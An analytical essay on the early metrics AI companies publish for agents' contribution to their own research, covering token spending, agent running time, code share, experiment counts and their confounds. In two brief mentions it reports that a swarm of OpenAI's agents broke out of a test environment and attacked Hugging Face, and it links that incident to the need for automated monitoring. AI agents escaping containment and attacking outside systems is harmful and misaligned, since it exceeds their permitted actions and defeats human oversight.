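# Measuring what AI agents contribute to research, and why the early metrics are preliminary

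## What the first figures claim to measure

A coding agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, writing and running code, checking the results and trying again, with limited human input. The companies that build the most capable AI models now use coding agents in much of their research and engineering, and in 2026 some of them began to publish figures on that use. The figures cover the money and running time that agents use, the code and experiments that researchers produce with them, the tasks that agents complete, and the share of the work that AI leads. Most of the figures don't measure whether AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, which is what most readers want to learn from them.

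A session is one stretch of an agent's work, from a researcher's request to the point where the agent stops or the researcher ends it. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run crashed overnight, and the agent would open the logs, try a fix, launch a short test and report back. Researchers often keep several sessions open at once. An agent can also start subagents, which are further agents that do parts of the job. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, usually a word or part of one. Companies count usage in tokens and bill customers by them. The API price is the published price per token for outside customers, which is not what a laboratory pays to run its own model.

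These units can change independently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the most detailed of the early publications, includes subagents in its counts of agents running at once. If a new version of a tool splits each request among eight subagents where the old version worked alone, the count jumps, even though the researcher has requested no extra work and may not get better results.

### From an idea to a training run

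*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. There is a lot of work between these stages. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to decide that the idea deserves time and computing power, then assemble the data, write the training code, and write an evaluation, which is a test that can detect any improvement. The team launches small training runs across many machines, watches them for crashes and unsafe behaviour, fixes bugs, and compares the results with those from the old mix. If the gain holds up at larger scale, the team uses the new mix in a core training run, one of the large runs behind the company's main models. The idea doesn't improve anything the company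 will use until then. OpenAI notes that a failure at any point can hold up the whole process.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the same work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor runs, fix bugs and collect data. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI appeared to provide most of its value in engineering. Agents have taken on much more since then, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

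Help that reaches only some stages has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose an idea takes ten working days from proposal to verdict, and four of those days go on writing code. Agents cut the four days to one. Coding now goes four times as fast, while the idea takes seven days instead of ten, which is about 1.4 times as fast. In general, if agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by

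1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.4, even instant coding would give an overall speedup of no more than about 1.7 times. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Toner and colleagues treat it as one model among several. In a second, AI takes over more and more of the stages, so p rises towards 1 and the limit on the speedup disappears. In a third, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that agents cannot yet do. The workshop's participants did not agree on which to expect, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, with computing power as a further limit.

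### The chain from resources to progress

Each published figure is meant to measure one stage in a chain from resources to research progress. Agents consume resources, which they and researchers use to carry out activity, such as writing code, launching experiments and answering technical questions. Some of this activity produces output, meaning work that does what the researcher needed. Some of that output contributes to research progress, meaning more capable models, or equally capable ones that need less computing power.

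| Link | Published figures at this link | What a rise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Spending at API prices, tokens, running time, number of agents at once | Whether the agents did anything useful |
| Activity | Code contributed, experiments per researcher | Whether anyone needed the code or learned from the experiments |
| Output | Success rates on the tasks that researchers give to agents | Whether the tasks mattered, and who would have done them otherwise |
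| Research progress | Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score per model | How much of the change came from agents |

Some figures fit these categories less neatly. Merged code, which a team has accepted into its shared codebase, falls between activity and output, because acceptance is some evidence of quality but little evidence of importance. Anthropic's index of how much of its research work its model Claude leads is a ratio, so it measures who does the work at the middle links but not how much work there is. Terms also differ between publications. OpenAI's November 2026 update, also titled *Research acceleration*, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, where "outputs" means improvements in model capabilities, the last row of the table.

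Growth in token use leads to proportional growth in experiments, and then in knowledge, only if the conversion rate at each step holds, and agents are likely to change those rates. When an experiment takes an afternoon of a researcher's time, the researcher thinks about whether to run it. When it takes one sentence to an agent, researchers run weaker experiments too. A tenfold increase in tokens could then accompany a threefold increase in experiments and a much smaller gain in knowledge. The conversion rates could also improve if better agents waste less.

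### Uplift, and why a count does not give it

Uplift is how much faster or better work goes with AI than the same work would have gone without it. A count of the work done with AI gives only one side of that comparison, because the same work was never done without it.

Suppose a team ran 20 experiments in January and 60 in August, and adopted agents in between. The count tripled, but over the same months the company doubled the team's computing power, which alone would have raised the count to 40. The uplift in experiments from agents is therefore 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Now suppose agents made experiments so easy to launch that 20 of the 60 tested ideas nobody would have bothered with before, and that those 20 led nowhere. The August count is still 60, but only 40 of those experiments were worth running. The team would have run that many without agents, so there is no uplift in worthwhile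 experiments.

The extra computing power in the example is a confound, which is something other than the agents' contribution that changes a metric. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher rose through 2026 alongside the adoption of Codex, its coding agent, but acknowledges that its available computing power has also grown significantly since 2025.

Measures further down the chain are also confounded. At Anthropic, scores on a capability index have risen faster since late 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of that acceleration. The analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the same acceleration using the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D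 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because spending covers much more than computing power for training runs, but they still suggest quite different contributions from agents.

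Comparing how long "the same work" takes with and without agents is also difficult because researchers with agents do different work. For example, a researcher who would never have spent a day building a tool to display results might have an agent build it in ten minutes. The agent is much faster than a person would have been, but it saves the researcher no time, because they would otherwise have gone without the tool. They gain only the tool, whose value is uncertain.

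### Use, share and speed

Public discussion often merges three separate questions: how much a laboratory uses agents, how much of the work the agents do, and how much they speed up research. Chan and colleagues distinguish the extent of automation from its effect on AI progress. They propose fourteen metrics covering both, as well as human oversight, because they think no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

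Figures for how much agents are used are easily misread as figures for what they produce. Kahn (2026) opens the newspaper article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* by saying that OpenAI gets over three days of "research output" from its agents for each day its human researchers work. But the OpenAI sentence he later quotes refers to 3.1 agent-workdays "of effort", and an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent makes any progress. Kahn's reading is wrong, though OpenAI's choice of unit and of the word "effort" makes the mistake easy.

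The share of the work that agents do also doesn't show how much they speed up research. Agents could write nearly all of a laboratory's code, but the gain in speed would be small if researchers spent the hours they saved on checking it. Another agent might do very little of the work but find the one bug that would have stalled a training run for a week.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend on whether they measure individuals or a whole company. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups several times larger than the acceleration METR estimated for the company's models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. Even Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding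 to METR's assessment, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### OpenAI's post of September 2026

OpenAI published its post on 6 September 2026 without naming an individual author. According to Kahn, this was days after the company began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra and weeks after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said it published the post because the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading laboratories to be able to debate the subject. It also hoped to encourage other companies to disclose, and to help the field develop shared measurement standards.

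This is based on the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI), which OpenAI believes companies should be legally required to report on. OpenAI defines RSI as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, while The Indian Express uses the term only for a system that designs its own successor with no human intervention. A laboratory whose agents save its staff some time is already making progress on RSI as OpenAI defines it, but may be nowhere near building a system that designs its own successor.

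The post was a real advance in disclosure. In January, Toner and colleagues had written that public evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases from companies, which may choose what to share with investors in mind. Naam, who thinks popular forecasts of AI progress are far too fast, credits OpenAI with the first month-by-month record of how often agents succeed at real tasks of various lengths inside an AI company. But the evidence is still voluntary and comes from the company itself. Outside assessors also face limits. Anthropic, for example, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

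The post's most noticed claim was that OpenAI had reached its goal, announced the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) raises the obvious objection that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

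It is also hard to show that a system fails to meet the definition, which includes no required success rate and no fixed set of test tasks. The longest tasks for which the text of the post gives a figure would take a person four to eight hours, at most a working day, so the only support for the "few days" in the definition is OpenAI's own statement. The system is said to work "under human direction", so evidence that researchers often step in to correct it does not refute the claim. The word "intern" does little to clarify the meaning. The full title of Cawley's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (2026) continues with "to carry out menial tasks", which poorly describes several days of skilled research.

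OpenAI is more guarded about its measurement efforts in general, which it calls "still preliminary". It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind the particular metrics because research has many possible bottlenecks. It concludes that the findings are consistent with a common impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. This is a modest conclusion, since the same findings would also be consistent with a small acceleration, or with heavy use that mostly adds low-value work.

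OpenAI explains in an appendix on methods that indicators such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how they relate to research progress. Success rates on researchers' real tasks are closer to that progress and may be more informative, but OpenAI considers such measures difficult to build and to check. The tools also change quickly, so a series that runs from January to August may compare rather different products.

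OpenAI also uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median for such a broad group can shift when the company hires more of one kind of employee, even if nobody changes how they work. The usage metrics cover most, but not all, use of coding agents. If the logs captured a larger share of that use as the year went on, some of the recorded growth would be due to more complete logging.

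## Dollars, tokens and running time

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of coding agents mainly in dollars. It reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference (running a trained model) at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday people in the research organisation put in. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

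Usage had been very low a few months earlier. Tunguz, a technology investor who discussed the post on his blog, gives a median of $14 a day for late March. That fits OpenAI's chart in the post. Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced the chart on his weblog, describes a line that stays near zero through February and reaches about $50 by April and $150 by June. It levels off at $150 to $165 into July, then climbs to about $600 in August. Most of the rise therefore came within a few weeks of late July.

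OpenAI's November update put the October median at $2,400 a day, up 62% from September, and the 90th percentile at $23,000, up 105%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures as $1,500 and $11,000. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

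| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Agent running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | | |
| June to July | $150 to $165 | | |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has estimated the growth rate. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* uses breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at some date. The median most recently rose 62% in a month, which means doubling in about six weeks, a little slower than the title states.

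Heavy users account for much of the total. Out of every 100 researchers in October, the top ten together used at least $230,000 a day, while the bottom fifty used at most $120,000. The 90th percentile of daily use was nearly 12 times the median in mid-August, about 7 times in September and nearly 10 times in October. OpenAI writes that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, which is true from September to October, but these rounded figures show no steady widening since August. A tenth of researchers use more than $23,000 a day, so TechRadar misreads the figure when it describes researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day".

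Nobody pays these sums, although Tunguz multiplies $7,000 a day out to $2.5 million a year for each heavy user and calls it operating expense. OpenAI instead gives up chips and electricity that it could have used for training or sold to customers, and the published figures don't show what those would have been worth.

### What a rise in spending is made of

Spending at API prices is the product of three quantities:

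spending = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

A rise in spending can come from any of the three. Only the number of tasks roughly measures the amount of work, and OpenAI hasn't published it alongside the other two.

Suppose a researcher's daily spending rises from $162, a value on the July plateau, to $600 in August, which is 3.7 times as much. Over the same weeks, the researcher switches to a new model that costs twice as much per token and uses 1.5 times as many tokens on a typical task, which triples the cost of a task. The number of tasks has therefore risen by a factor of 3.7 / (2 × 1.5), or about 1.2. If the price per token had halved instead, and tokens per task had stayed the same, the same rise in spending would mean 7.4 times as many tasks.

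Something like the model switch may have happened. Willison guesses that spending rose sharply in late July because staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed his guess, and on 7 August, while spending was still rising, the company restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. If researchers used the model before its release, their tokens had no published price at the time, so someone at OpenAI had to choose one. The September post gives no method for that choice.

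Spending figures alone can make AI use look stalled when it is growing. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, tracks what its business customers spend on AI. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that these customers spent only 1.65% more on tokens in October than in September, while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. If both changes cover the same month, the customers used about 29% more tokens.

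ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index on which the average price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents by 5 September. Such an average can fall without any provider cutting prices, if customers move to cheaper models or if cheaper types of token make up more of their use.

### Input, output and cached tokens

Most providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost the most because the model generates them one at a time. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less. Cached input tokens are much cheaper still, because the model has already processed that text and the provider can reuse the stored results.

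Agents need the same text again constantly. A language model has no memory between one call and the next, so at every step the software around it sends the whole history of the session back in, including the request, the files the agent has opened, the commands it has run and their results. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, compares the result to a snowball. If the session starts with c tokens of context and each step adds d more, then over n steps the model reads

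n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. The second term grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. Suppose that c is 10,000 and d is 2,000. After 50 steps the agent has read 2.95 million tokens, although the session contains only about 108,000 tokens of distinct text. After 100 steps it has read 10.9 million, so doubling the length of the session has multiplied the input by 3.7.

The next table shows the cost of the 50-step session at invented but realistic prices, assuming the agent wrote half of the text added at each step.

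| Token type | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 108,000 | $5.00 | $0.54 |
| Cached input | 2,842,000 | $0.50 | $1.42 |
| Output | 50,000 | $25.00 | $1.25 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | | $3.21 |

Output makes up less than 2% of the tokens but 39% of the cost. Without the discount for cached text, the same session would cost $16, or five times as much. A figure "at API prices" therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the cached rate, which is unclear from the September post. A count of all tokens has a different weakness, because almost all of them come from rereading.

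OpenAI has also published a series that counts only output tokens, in *How agents are transforming work*. By June 2026, the median active user in the research department was producing 56 times as many output tokens as in November 2025, compared with 32 times as many in customer support, 27 in engineering and 13 in the legal department. Prices cannot distort this series, and rereading hardly affects it, but a model that reasons at greater length before answering will produce more output on the same task. Because the series covers only active users, the median also describes a changing group of people.

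Switching tools can change token counts even more than switching models. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that an agent working on a coding task uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with a chatbot about code, and that most of the difference is input. During the period covered by OpenAI's output series, staff across the company were moving from chatbots to Codex. An employee who takes the same question to an agent instead of a chatbot can therefore add far more tokens to the company's count without asking for anything new.

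### The same task at very different cost

Bai and colleagues ran the most thorough study so far of how agents use tokens. They gave eight models the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults that users reported in open-source software, with tests to check each repair. Each model worked in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, and attempted every problem four times without human help.

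Cost varied between runs even when the model, problem and framework were the same. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the largest difference was 30-fold. When the researchers ranked each problem's four runs by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files, which suggests that they were repeating work without making progress.

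Token use also differed between models. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The ranking was much the same on the 230 problems that every model solved and on the 100 that every model failed, so the differences were not simply due to some models stopping early on hard problems. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. Models generally used more tokens when they failed than when they succeeded, by under half a million for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

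Chance differences between runs mostly average out over a month of a laboratory's sessions, but differences between models don't, because a whole research organisation may adopt a new model within days, shifting everyone's tokens per task together. That would produce a sudden step like the one in OpenAI's chart, and we can't tell from the chart alone whether the researchers were also giving agents more to do.

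Token counts are also a poor guide to how long an agent's work would have taken a person. Software developers had rated the SWE-bench problems by how long a professional would need to fix them. Bai and colleagues compared that ranking with the ranking by tokens used and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. An agent sometimes has to search an entire codebase to fix a problem that looks trivial to a person, and sometimes finds the fix for a hard-looking problem at once.

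The study is limited evidence about research at OpenAI. All eight models date from 2025, and only three of the 500 problems were rated as taking more than four hours. Research tasks can run much longer, and a researcher who is watching can stop an agent that has gone wrong, which nobody did in the experiment. I expect these effects to exist inside a laboratory too, but to differ in size.

Token use also depends on how people write their requests. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared different specifications of the same coding tasks and found that careful specification can substantially reduce token use on some of them. Token use could therefore fall as researchers get better at directing agents, even if the agents do the same work.

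### The price of a fixed level of capability

One could correct the dollar figures for falling prices if prices fell at a steady, known rate. Economists have tried to measure that rate, but their results depend on what they hold constant.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, held benchmark scores constant. They took three benchmarks (difficult science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified) and worked out what it cost to run each model on them, by multiplying the tokens the model used by their price at the time. Then they fitted the equation

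log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time and the logit is a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in cost over time for a given score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This applies to models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, and the decline across all models was only about half as large. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark most like agents' daily work, rests on just 21 data points and has wide error margins.

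Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest and best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. This rise matters more for OpenAI's figures than the falling price of a fixed level of capability. A company with a model good enough to sort its invoices can stay at that level and pay less over time, but researchers at a leading laboratory generally move to the best model they can get. Their cost per task could therefore rise even while every fixed level of capability becomes cheaper.

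In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for the wider market from 21,024 posted prices. An index that follows each model's own price fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from thousands of benchmark scores and measured how the price of a given capability changed. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In the central estimate, the whole decline happened in 2025, and the price was roughly flat from January to July 2026.

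A fall of 40% a year is far slower than a fall by a factor of 5 to 10. Part of the reason is that Zhu measured the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of completing a benchmark and followed mainly the cheapest models at each level. But in Zhu's data, even the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell by only about 37% a year, so Gundlach and colleagues' focus on the cheapest models is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two studies also cover different periods and different benchmarks.

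The most useful number for OpenAI's figures would be the price of a completed task. Zhu tried to estimate it but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. Three versions of the index gave conflicting directions, and every interval included zero, mainly because Zhu had only one measurement of tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The revised paper withdraws the result for completed tasks that the first version reported. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but the index covers only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so it cannot test it.

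So August's $600 and October's $2,400 can't be reliably converted into numbers of comparable tasks. OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by valuing all its usage at constant prices, as discussed in a later section.

### What an agent-workday contains

Running time has the advantage of not depending on prices. But an agent that runs round the clock logs three agent-workdays every day. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is about 25 hours, little more than one agent running for a full day. The October figure of 5.7 per calendar day is almost 46 hours, or an average of 1.9 agents per researcher running at any moment.

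The figures 3.1 and 5.7 are not directly comparable, because OpenAI switched from agent-workdays per human workday to agent-workdays per calendar day between its two posts. If researchers work five days out of seven, 3.1 per human workday equals about 2.2 per calendar day. The increase from August to October was then about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold if the units are ignored. The May figure, one eleventh of 5.7, is about 0.5 per calendar day, or 0.7 per human workday. This agrees with OpenAI's earlier statement that, until June, agents ran for less time than people worked.

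Median spending rose about fourfold between mid-August and October, clearly more than running time did. The comparison is rough because the spending figure is for a typical researcher, while running time covers everyone. Still, it suggests that an hour of running time came to cost about 1.5 times as much, so part of the recent growth in spending probably came from higher token prices or more tokens per hour.

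The September post doesn't define running time, so it's unclear whether time spent waiting counts. Suppose an agent monitors a training run for 24 hours, checking it for 20 seconds every ten minutes. If waiting counts, the agent has run for three agent-workdays. If only the time when the model is working counts, the total is 48 minutes, or a tenth of an agent-workday. Infobae describes the November measure as active time, which suggests that waiting is excluded, although an agent waiting for a test to finish might also count as active. The distinction matters because monitoring runs was among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August.

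OpenAI also doesn't say whether the 3.1 counts each subagent's hours separately. Suppose an agent splits an eight-hour job among eight subagents, which finish in an hour. The job still takes one agent-workday if each subagent's hour counts, but only an eighth of one if just the main session counts. In the second case, the company's total falls just because the work went faster. Faster chips or better software for serving the model would also reduce the total. Retries raise it, since an agent that fails and starts over logs more time than one that succeeds on the first try.

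Counts of simultaneous agents look more dramatic than running time because they record peaks. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and over 10% at least 16, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A researcher whose agent launches 15 subagents for two minutes reaches 16 for that day. The average of 1.9 gives a better idea of overall activity.

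Anthropic has said it runs about 30,000 agents simultaneously. That would amount to 90,000 agent-workdays a day if that many ran day and night, but the total could be a small fraction of that if 30,000 was a brief peak. To compare the figure with OpenAI's, one would also need to know how many people the agents worked for and whether the count includes subagents.

Tunguz suspects that much of OpenAI's ratio comes from agents working through the night. He treats the nights as two extra shifts, assumes that half of their output is scrap, and concludes that researchers get about twice as much finished work as before. He bases the scrap rate on OpenAI's finding that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. But those tasks succeeded, so their output was not scrap. His estimate also assumes that an hour of agent time is worth an hour of a researcher's time,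 which nobody has shown.

Some evidence about working hours comes from outside the laboratories. Ramp's economists reasoned that if agents were increasingly working on their own, businesses' use of AI would spread more evenly over the week. According to Freedom Bunker, it became less even. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. An even spread would give Sunday 14.3%. Ramp concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Its customers are mostly not AI laboratories, and OpenAI's researchers may well leave far more agents running overnight. A breakdown of those agents' running time by hour and weekday would show whether they do, and should be easy to produce from the same logs.

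### When token use becomes a target

All these distortions can arise when everyone is trying to do useful work. Tokenmaxxing, the practice of using tokens for their own sake, is a different problem. If a company sets token targets or ranks its staff by tokens on a leaderboard, the easiest way to do well is to waste tokens. An employee can choose the most expensive model for every job, have five agents attempt what one could do, or leave sessions running overnight on unimportant tasks. The company's usage figures then rise, but they are no longer evidence that people find agents helpful.

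Uber encouraged tokenmaxxing among its staff and offered incentives for it, ITPro reports. The company spent its annual AI budget in four months and then had to cap each user's spending. Accenture had a milder form of the problem and told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks, after employees outside engineering ran up large bills on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. Neither account includes an estimate of how much of the usage was worthless, so the cases show how strongly incentives can drive token counts, but not how much waste to expect elsewhere.

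I know of no evidence that OpenAI rewards its researchers for using tokens, but a weaker version of the problem can arise without rewards. When a business pays $600 for tokens, it presumably expects at least $600 worth of help. A researcher who doesn't pay for tokens has no reason to apply that standard, and may launch an agent on the chance that it finds something worth a few dollars. Limits on computing power must restrain this somewhat, but OpenAI hasn't described how it rations agent use among its staff.

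### What heavy use is good evidence for

Changes in price and in tokens per task are too small to explain all the growth in spending. Median spending rose from $14 a day in late March to $2,400 in October, about 170-fold in seven months. Gundlach and colleagues' cost of running the best models combines the other two factors in the spending formula, tokens per task and price per token. At the top of their range, 18-fold a year, that cost would rise about 5.4-fold in seven months. This leaves a roughly 30-fold increase in the number or size of the tasks. The calculation is crude, because the trend comes from benchmarks and a single new model can differ greatly from it. But even if the result is off by a factor of five, typical researchers at OpenAI gave agents several times as much to do in October as in March.

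Low use is also informative, and in some ways easier to interpret, because agents can't speed up the work of someone who hardly runs them. Median use at OpenAI was $14 a day in late March, so agents were probably doing little for the typical researcher there at the time, though they may have been doing more for the heaviest users. That figure is hard to reconcile with claims that agents had already transformed the work of most of the company's researchers by early spring.

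Running time is also a reasonable measure of how much there is to supervise, which is a concern in its own right after the attack on Hugging Face. The quality of the agents' work matters less here, because an agent can do damage without accomplishing anything useful. Agents run for nearly 46 hours per researcher per day, so no researcher can follow everything they do, and OpenAI has to rely on automated monitoring for most of it.

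## Counts of code and experiments

Heavy use shows that researchers give agents a lot to do. The next metrics count what the agents and researchers produce, mainly code and experiments. Both are easy to count because version-control software logs every code change and a computing cluster logs every job.

A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, then bundles one or more commits into a pull request for colleagues to review. If they approve, the developer merges the pull request into the main version of the shared code. A company can count lines, commits or pull requests, before or after review, and the results can differ enormously.

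### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure covers lines merged to production, so it leaves out code that researchers write for themselves and never add to the shared codebase. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

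Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its software for tracing lines back to Claude has gaps, and because the remaining lines include code that people didn't write either, such as files generated by other programs. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, a program generated 10 and people typed 10, Claude's share would be 80% of all lines but 89% of the lines written by Claude or people.

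Definitions can matter far more than that. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimated that the average across Anthropic at the time was closer to 50% of merged lines. It thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone runs once and discards. Discarded scripts are a large part of research. A researcher who plots the results of one training run has no reason to merge the plotting code, so merged lines describe engineering better than research.

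Outsiders can sometimes estimate AI's share of code without a company's help or access to its logs. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a neural network to recognise Python functions written by AI. They applied it to over 30 million commits by 170,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. This method applies one definition to everybody, but it needs access to the code, which laboratories keep private. An estimate from 2025 is also already old.

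### The same share with and without a gain

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much code people would have written without it. Suppose two companies each used to merge 100 lines of code a day, all written by their engineers. At the first, Claude now writes 80 of the 100 lines. At the second, the engineers still write 100 lines and Claude adds 400. Claude writes 80% of the code at both companies, but output hasn't changed at the first and is five times as high at the second.

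Anthropic also publishes a figure for volume, which helps. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The opening of the same article compares today's output with 2021–2025 instead. That period includes a year in which output was already rising, so the two comparisons can't both give exactly eight.)

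The two figures together give a rough estimate of how much of Claude's code is additional. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, Claude's 80% comes to 640 lines. At most 100 of those replace lines the engineer used to write, so at least 540 are additional. Most of Claude's code at Anthropic is therefore code the company would not have had at its 2024 rate of output, and the value of that extra code depends on what it is for.

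Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity rather than quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. That removes one reason for padding, although an agent may write long-winded code without any incentive.

Some of the additional work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, which customers' software uses to access its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so it gained a more reliable service rather than four years of saved labor. Neither the number of fixes nor the time estimate measures the value of that reliability.

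Counts of code have also risen sharply outside the laboratories. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 average. This probably doesn't mean that the world's programmers now get 14 times as much done.

### Experiments and computing power

An experiment is closer to research than a line of code is, since its purpose is to find something out. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI gives no absolute number in the text of its September post and doesn't define an experiment. Agents make it easy for a researcher to try 50 settings of the same training run, which OpenAI might count as one experiment or 50.

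Fortune (2026) reported the record as experiments "per researcher", which is a different measure from experiments per active experimenter. An active experimenter is presumably someone who ran at least one experiment in the period. Suppose that 50 out of 100 researchers run ten experiments each, and agents then enable another 30 researchers to run two each. The total rises from 500 to 560, and the average per researcher rises from 5 to 5.6, but the average per active experimenter falls from 10 to 7. If occasional experimenters stopped running experiments, the total would fall but the average per active experimenter would rise.

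The main confound is computing power. The number of experiments a laboratory runs depends on three things:

experiments = computing power × share in use ÷ computing power per experiment

Agents can keep a larger share of the machines in use, for example by restarting a crashed run overnight instead of leaving the machines idle until morning. They can also write more efficient code, so that each experiment needs less computing power. But buying more chips also increases the number of experiments, without any help from agents.

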